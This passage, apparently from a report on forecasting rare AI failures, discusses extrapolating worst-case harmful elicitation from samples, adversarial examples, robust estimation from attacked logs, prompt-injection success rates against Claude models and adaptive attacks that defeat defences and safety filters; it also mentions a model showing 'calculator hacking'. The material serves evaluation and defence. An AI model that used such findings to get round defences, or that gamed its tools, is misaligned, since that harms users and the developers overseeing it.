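A developer who sampled one reply to each of the first 1,000 prompts would almost certainly see no failure, but the line predicts that some prompt among 100,000 will produce the failure about one time in twelve.

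In their main test, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence instead of harmful replies in general.

The forecasts missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 2.4 for a log-normal curve fitted to all the scores. They were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the team extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000. Given the average of 1.7, the 28% outside a factor of ten must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. But most of these probabilities were tiny, so the average absolute error was below 0.02. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous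 than ones that are too high, and 34% of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for the log-normal curve.

In a smaller test that came closer to real use, the team sampled actual replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term from the instructions. The average error for the worst case was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the worst elicitation probability would exceed one half.

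Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude. Going from a thousand prompts to a billion would take six, and nobody has checked whether the linear trend holds that far. They also drew the evaluation and deployment prompts from the same source and did not study what happens when the two differ. They hope that past queries will often represent future ones, but acknowledge that adversaries may adapt and that users may find new applications.

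### When the near misses are the wrong kind

Even when the evaluation and deployment prompts come from the same source, the forecast can be wrong if some kinds of prompt are rare. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 belongs to an especially dangerous kind. An evaluation set of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 100,000 will almost certainly contain several. If the evaluation set contains none, the line describes only the ordinary prompts, and the forecast can be far too low.

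*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the method on WildChat prompts that the dataset marks as toxic. The observable was the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the forecast from 44 prompts was too low at some deployment sizes. At the size where each model's forecast was furthest below the actual worst case, the actual worst case was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. These factors overstate the usual error because they come from the worst size for each model and because 44 prompts is a very small sample.

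The direction of the error also varied. In a separate analysis of a similar score for one small model, the forecast was too low on average with 1,000 evaluation prompts and too high with 5,000 or 25,000. For several other WildChat measures, such as the length of replies, it was usually too high. Schwarzer and Niekum think such scores level off near a maximum while the fitted line keeps rising. Because the error can go in either direction, a developer can't correct the forecast with a standard safety margin.

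Comparing the evaluation and deployment prompts as a whole may not reveal the problem. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of prompts can be almost identical by common measures of overall difference, including the KL divergence, and still have very different worst cases. Their construction adds about two extreme prompts to a deployment of any large size $N$. As $N$ grows, these prompts affect the overall comparison less, but they still determine the worst case.

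In an experiment based on a game in which users try to make a model reveal a password, the forecast was typically off by about 1.8 orders of magnitude when the evaluation and deployment sets contained the same types of attack. The error grew to about 3.7 orders of magnitude when the evaluation set contained only the mildest type and the deployment set contained only the others.

Schwarzer and Niekum address this by fine-tuning the model so that a line through the highest scores in a small set predicts the highest scores in a large one. In the password game, this reduced the squared error about 60-fold, with or without the mismatch, though the training included examples of the same mismatch. Their first attempt on toxic WildChat prompts left the model answering ordinary questions mostly with asterisks. A gentler version kept ordinary replies almost entirely normal and reduced the squared error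 3.2-fold. The fine-tuning makes future forecasts more reliable, but it requires a large set of training prompts and does not help with unforeseen kinds of prompts.

Angell and colleagues improved a different part of the method, replacing the fixed harmful sentence with estimates of the probability that a model gives any harmful reply. They found that rewording a request could change this probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Qwen2.5-7B's estimated probability rose from zero to 14%. Their forecasts from 30% of 7,725 reworded requests accurately predicted the worst case among the other 70%. This is an easy test of extrapolation, because the second set was little more than twice as large as the first, and the random split put rewordings of the same requests in both.

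Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate rare probabilities directly in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They find the worst tenth of replies, for example, then generate prompts similar to those that caused them and repeat the process. Four such stages reach events with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the method needs as few as 200 evaluations. But the probability refers to an artificial mix of prompts generated from another model's vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues warn that the results are suitable for comparing models under the same conditions and do not estimate how often users will meet the behaviour.

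### How far can an unrepresentative source serve?

Outsiders who cannot see a company's logs can replay conversations from WildChat instead, but the resulting estimates are off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat figure comes from 100,000 conversations replayed through each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The old conversations give a rough idea of how common a misbehaviour is but are a weak guide to whether a new model improves on the last.

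Sheahan and Carroll extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at a rate similar to that in real use, although those conversations were recorded with models that didn't have the fault. Old inputs can therefore expose a new fault if they include the situations that trigger it.

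Conversation records often do not include agentic work. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misalignment most closely tied to agentic use than for the rest. That is hard to reconcile with their average factor of 3.6 for all eight kinds, including these six. A few extreme cases may account for the larger figure. A separate statistical comparison also found significantly worse forecasts for the six.

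Recent production traffic has gaps too. Williams and colleagues excluded business customers, temporary chats, attached files, users who withhold their data, employees' conversations, Codex and anything sent through OpenAI's programming interface (API). They checked the forecasts against traffic with the same exclusions, so the average factor of 1.75 does not apply to those uses. Weighting cannot fill these gaps, because there are no records to weight. If the excluded uses made up 30% of all traffic and misbehaviour were five times as common in them as in the sample, the overall rate would be 2.2 times the sample's rate.

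A new capability creates the same problem even for a company with complete logs. If a developer gives the next model access to users' email, no earlier conversation shows what users will ask it to do with their messages. Williams and colleagues accept that sampling more old conversations cannot reveal such risks, and recommend other kinds of safety testing.

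## When an adversary chooses the inputs or corrupts the record

All the estimates so far assume that nobody chooses inputs to make them wrong. Without this assumption, there are two separate problems. A developer may have an accurate estimate of how a model responds to ordinary users, but then face someone who searches for the most harmful input. Or an adversary may interfere with data collection, making the estimate wrong even for ordinary users.

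### Typical and worst-case disturbances

Suppose that a small disturbance $\delta$ with $d$ components changes a model's output by $g\cdot\delta$, where the vector $g$ contains the output's sensitivity to each component. Among all disturbances of length $s$, the worst is parallel to $g$ and changes the output by $s|g|$. In a random direction, the effects of the components mostly cancel, and the typical (root-mean-square) change is

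$$\frac{s\,|g|}{\sqrt d}.$$

In 10,000 dimensions, the typical response to a disturbance in a random direction is a hundredth of the worst case. Trying more random directions barely helps, because fewer than one in a million would produce even 5% of the worst-case change. An average response estimated from natural variation is therefore not an upper bound on the response an attacker can cause.

In a linear system, a developer could calculate the bound from the whole vector $g$. But this requires natural variation in every direction, and the sampling errors add up. If each of 10,000 estimated sensitivities has a standard error of $e$, the estimated vector will have a length of about $100e$ even if the output is not sensitive to anything.

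*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves a similar result for models that sort inputs into categories. If the boundary between two categories curves only gently, random noise that changes the category has to be roughly $\sqrt d$ times as large as the smallest disturbance that can. An attacker who controls only a random $m$-dimensional subspace needs a disturbance about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as large as that smallest one. In 10,000 dimensions, controlling 1% of the directions therefore reduces the factor from about 100 to about 10.

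These factors do not carry over to chatbots, because prompts consist of words, which do not vary along continuous directions. Chatbots still have the underlying problem, because an attacker can search for combinations of changes that ordinary users almost never produce.

### Errors in noise and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model get it wrong. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that ordinary errors on noisy images already imply that such examples exist. Take an image that a model classifies correctly, and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. If the boundary of the category is flat and lies at distance $D$, the noise crosses it with probability $\mu=\Phi(-D/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$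 is the cumulative normal distribution. So

$$D=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

With $\sigma=0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is at distance 0.23. For small colour images with 3,072 pixel values, the noise typically has length $0.1\sqrt{3072}\approx5.5$, about 24 times that distance. A developer can therefore use random disturbances alone to predict that a very small attack will succeed.

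Ford and colleagues compared this linear prediction with the nearest errors that a search algorithm could find in several image networks. Most results were close to the prediction. The largest deviation was in a network trained on adversarial examples, where the nearest errors were further away than predicted.

One of their examples also shows how such a forecast can mislead. For a photograph of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies were classified as "miniature poodle", which implied an error of that kind at distance 0.246. The search found one at 0.189, but it also found a different kind of error at 0.024. The forecast was fairly accurate for the kind of error it was based on, but the nearest error found was about ten times closer than the forecast distance.

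Ford and colleagues use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to show that, for networks with boundaries of any shape, the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is at most $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. A high error rate in noise can therefore prove that a model is vulnerable, but because the nearest error can be much closer than this bound, a low rate cannot prove that the model is safe.

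The noise test is still an easy way to check a defence. Several published defences only made errors harder for the usual search algorithms to find, and none reduced errors in noise. The test is not conclusive, because one network for handwritten digits did become more robust to small attacks without improving in noise. Protection against attacks can also worsen performance when there is no attack. Under a severe change of contrast, a network trained on adversarial examples was 55% accurate, compared with 86% for an ordinary network.

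Later work shows that ordinary errors are a limited guide to adversarial ones. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, studied an artificial image task with almost unlimited training data. Ordinary errors were mostly on difficult images near the true boundary between categories, but adversarial examples existed almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. Restricting the attacks to images that the task could produce reduced adversarial errors by 90%, so most of the attacks had used directions in which the natural data never vary.

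*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes probabilistic robustness, which requires a model to withstand most disturbances of a given size rather than all of them. Developers can estimate it by sampling disturbances at random. It is a sensible goal for accidental disturbances, but an attacker will look for the ones that the model can't withstand.

### Failure rates for language models under attack

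For language models, the most relevant figures concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results for two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and VentureBeat reports results for an older version working through a graphical interface. The last column shows what the success rate would be if attempts were independent and each succeeded with the single-attempt probability.

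| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | almost 100% |

Repeated attempts raise the success rate a lot, but less than they would if each attempt were independent. For Opus 4.6, independent attempts would have reached 79% after only eight tries. Some attacks probably succeed easily in this setting while others almost never work. The single-attempt rate doesn't show this variation, so we can't use it to forecast how often a persistent attacker will succeed.

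The setting matters even more. In a constrained coding environment, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a harm rate depends not only on the model but also on how the testers look for harm, how they score it and which threat they have in mind. A harm rate from ordinary use is measured when almost nobody is looking for harm.

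None of these sources compares ordinary-use failure rates with attack success across the same models, so they don't directly test whether the first predicts the second. In the reverse direction, Williams and colleagues found that OpenAI's Challenging Prompts predicted changes in ordinary use little better than a coin toss.

### A record with one bad entry

The second problem is a corrupted record. Take the system $x(t+1)=0.8\,x(t)+w(t)$, where $w(t)$ now stands for any disturbance, including a hostile one. Least squares, the usual regression method, estimates the coefficient as

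$$\hat a=\frac{\sum_t x(t)\,x(t+1)}{\sum_t x(t)^2}=0.8+\frac{\sum_t x(t)\,w(t)}{\sum_t x(t)^2}.$$

The last term averages out if the disturbances have mean zero and are unrelated to the current state. If an attacker instead adds 1 at a random 30% of steps, the state and the disturbances are both positive on average, and the estimate settles at 0.96 no matter how long the record is. Subtracting the means would correct this error, but not the error caused by an attacker whose pushes depend on the state.

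The $l_1$-norm estimator minimises the sum of absolute errors instead of squared errors. With one variable,

$$\sum_t|x(t+1)-a\,x(t)|=\sum_t|x(t)|\,\left|\frac{x(t+1)}{x(t)}-a\right|,$$

so the estimate is a weighted median of the ratios between successive values, with weights $|x(t)|$. If there is no other noise, every undisturbed step has a ratio of exactly 0.8. The estimate is exactly right whenever these steps have more than half of the total weight, regardless of how large the attacks are.

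The table shows three short records. In the second, someone pushes the system itself from 6.4 to 64, and it then decays as usual. In the third, the system is undisturbed but someone changes 6.4 to 64 in the log.

| Record | Least squares | $l_1$ estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 8, 6.4, 5.12, 4.10, 3.28 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10, 8, 64, 51.2, 40.96, 32.77 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 10, 8, 64, 5.12, 4.10, 3.28 | 0.22 | 0.08 |

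The push does not affect the $l_1$ estimate, but the false log entry makes it worse than the least squares estimate. The false entry changes two ratios, 64/8 and 5.12/64. The second has a weight of 64, more than all the others combined, so it determines the estimate. An unweighted median of the five ratios would still give 0.8. A developer therefore needs to know whether an attacker can disturb the system, edit the log or both, because a method that withstands one kind of attack may fail badly under the other.

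### Attacks at random times

Kim and Lavaei (2024), in *Prevailing against Adversarial Noncentral Disturbances*, prove that the $l_1$ estimator recovers a linear system with many variables exactly, after a finite time and with high probability. The attacker may know the system's whole history and may always push in the same direction. The theorem has four main conditions:

- At each step, whatever has happened before, the chance of an attack is less than one half.
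- Nothing disturbs the system between attacks.
- The attacks move the state in every direction.
- The system is stable, so the effect of each push fades.

The first condition limits the timing of attacks as well as their number. If the attacker cannot choose when to strike, the attacked steps' share of the total weight is, on average, the same as their share of the steps in the record. An attacker who could wait until the state was large might control more than half of the weight with far fewer attacks.

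The third condition is there because only the attacks make the system vary in this setting. The guaranteed recovery time is roughly proportional to $1/(p(1-2p)^2)$, where $p$ is the probability of an attack. It is about 38 times as long at $p=0.47$ as at $p=0.1$, and it also grows when attacks are very rare. In simulations with attacks that were almost always positive, the estimator recovered the system at $p=0.47$ and failed at $p=0.5$, while least squares failed throughout.

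The requirement of no other disturbance is the least realistic. Suppose the state is positive, ordinary noise affects every step, and 30 steps in every hundred also get a large upward push. About half the steps lie above the fitted line, and these include the 30 pushed steps, so only about 20 of the other 70 can lie above it. The line is therefore too high for those 70 steps, and a longer record doesn't correct this.

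The conditions become stricter when the researcher sees only part of the state, because one attack can affect many later measurements. In *System Identification from Partial Observations under Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Kim and Lavaei require $p<1/(4k-2)$, where a larger $k$ means the estimated model uses more past inputs. With $k=5$, this allows attacks on fewer than 5.6% of steps. The estimate is no longer exact in general, but its error shrinks exponentially as $k$ grows.

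Kim and Lavaei (2025), in *Bridging Batch and Streaming Estimations to System Identification under Adversarial Attacks*, relax the limit to one half by accepting a larger error when attacks are frequent. They use the $l_2$-norm estimator, which minimises the sum of the error vectors' unsquared lengths. They also assume that measurements are free of noise and attacks are infrequent, on the grounds that systems such as power grids already detect and correct most attacks, but chatbots have no comparable guarantee.

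### An attacker who never stops

If the attacker can act at every step, the data may not identify the system. For example, if the true coefficient is 0.8 and the attacker subtracts $0.3\,x(t)$ each time, the record follows $x(t+1)=0.5\,x(t)+\text{noise}$, and no estimator can distinguish this system from an unattacked one with coefficient 0.5. Kim, Fang and Lavaei (2026), in *On the Sharp Input-Output Analysis of Nonlinear Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, describe such an attacker as inducing "a new normal".

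The attacker can reverse the sign of the estimate. In an example from the 2024 paper, the attacker subtracts 1 when the state is positive and adds 1 when it is negative. Starting from 0.5 with a true coefficient of 0.8, the record is 0.5, −0.6, 0.52, −0.58, 0.53. Least squares gives about −1.0 and the $l_1$ estimator about −0.9. Both estimates predict that an upward push will lower the next value, when such a push would raise it.

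Forecasts based on the coefficient of 0.5 hold only while the attacker keeps behaving the same way. Similarly, a log of a well-regulated filter can be used to predict harm only while the developer keeps adjusting the filter. If a developer's log contains a constant stream of coordinated traffic, forecasts based on that log hold only while the traffic continues in the same way.

### Do the theorems apply to language models?

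Language models are not linear. The 2026 paper by Kim and colleagues extends the method to nonlinear systems whose output is approximately a weighted sum of known functions of recent inputs. If the sum covers the last $\tau$ inputs, the attack probability must be below $1/(2\tau)$, or 5% for $\tau=10$. Some error remains no matter how much data is collected. The paper proves that no estimator can do better in the worst case, although the proof allows attacks to grow larger as the record gets longer.

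The theorems do not guarantee anything for language models. Nobody knows a manageable list of functions that would work for a chatbot that reads thousands of tokens. Sampling also adds randomness to every reply, and attackers do not strike at random times. The methods for partly observed and nonlinear systems require the researcher to choose varied inputs, so they are experiments rather than purely observational estimates.

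Limiting the influence of unusual records is useful for common outcomes such as reply length, but it works poorly for rare misbehaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 conversations, and an attacker supplies 1% of the log, all of it failures. The measured rate rises to about 1,010 per 100,000. The median outcome is "no failure" with or without the attacker, so it contains no information about the rate, and a method that discarded unusual records would also discard the genuine failures. Limiting the weight of each user account would be more sensible, though an attacker with many accounts could get around it.

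### When attackers adapt to a defence

Even an accurate log of past attacks can lead to wrong predictions about a defense, because attackers may respond to it by changing technique. Suppose 90% of successful attacks in the log use one technique. Blocking it would reduce successes by 90% if attackers didn't change their behavior. If half of those affected switch to another technique that works equally well, the reduction is only 45%.

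Tests with fixed attacks have the same weakness. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed attacks with adaptive ones, which the attacker optimises against the particular defence. For each defence, the paper takes the most successful attack of each type. Averaged across defences, the success rate on Qwen3-4B was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. The gap on Llama 3.1 8B was 11.5 points. Some of the defences that looked strongest against fixed attacks let through as many as 50% of adaptive ones.

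An attacker that adapts can also change which defence works better. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), a method called BCT beat another called ACT against fixed attacks on OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B. Against an attacker trained with reinforcement learning, however, BCT let through 57.4% of attacks and ACT let through 37.0%. A developer who had chosen between them using past attacks would have picked BCT, which was weaker against the adaptive attacker.

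Even without an adaptive attacker, a defence can perform much worse on unfamiliar prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten safety-filter models. One was 57.2 percentage points less accurate on new prompts than on prompts from public datasets. The paper suggests that this filter may have overfitted to public benchmarks or been trained on the public test prompts.

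### Combining logs with stress tests

Forecasters can use logs to estimate how often people attempt an attack, and stress tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail, to estimate how often an attempt succeeds. If one conversation in 10,000 contains an attempt and 0.2% of attempts succeed, an attack succeeds in one conversation in 5 million. Replay would almost certainly miss successes this rare, since OpenAI does not expect its version to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Multiplying the two rates gives only a short-term forecast, because a technique that works will attract more attempts.

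A good stress test can also be far more informative than a large sample of ordinary prompts. Kaur compares the hypothesis that a model is unsafe with the hypothesis that it is acceptably safe. Suppose an attack campaign would succeed 90% of the time against the unsafe model and 10% against the safe one. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If ordinary prompts cause harm 0.1% of the time in the unsafe model and 0.05% in the safe one, it would take about 4,400 of them without harm to provide the same evidence.

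To judge a model's safety from a failed attack campaign, testers need to know how often the campaign succeeds against safe models as well as unsafe ones. If it succeeded 90% of the time against both, a failure would not help them tell which kind of model they had. Developers should therefore run the same attacks on models whose weaknesses they already know. They cannot estimate these rates from ordinary logs unless the logs contain comparable attacks.

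Recorded conversations can make stress tests more realistic. Testers could insert an attack into a real conversation, which should make the test harder for the model to recognise. They could then compare the result with a replay of the same conversation without the attack. The difference would measure the model's response to that attack in an ordinary conversation, but not its response to attacks the testers have not thought of.
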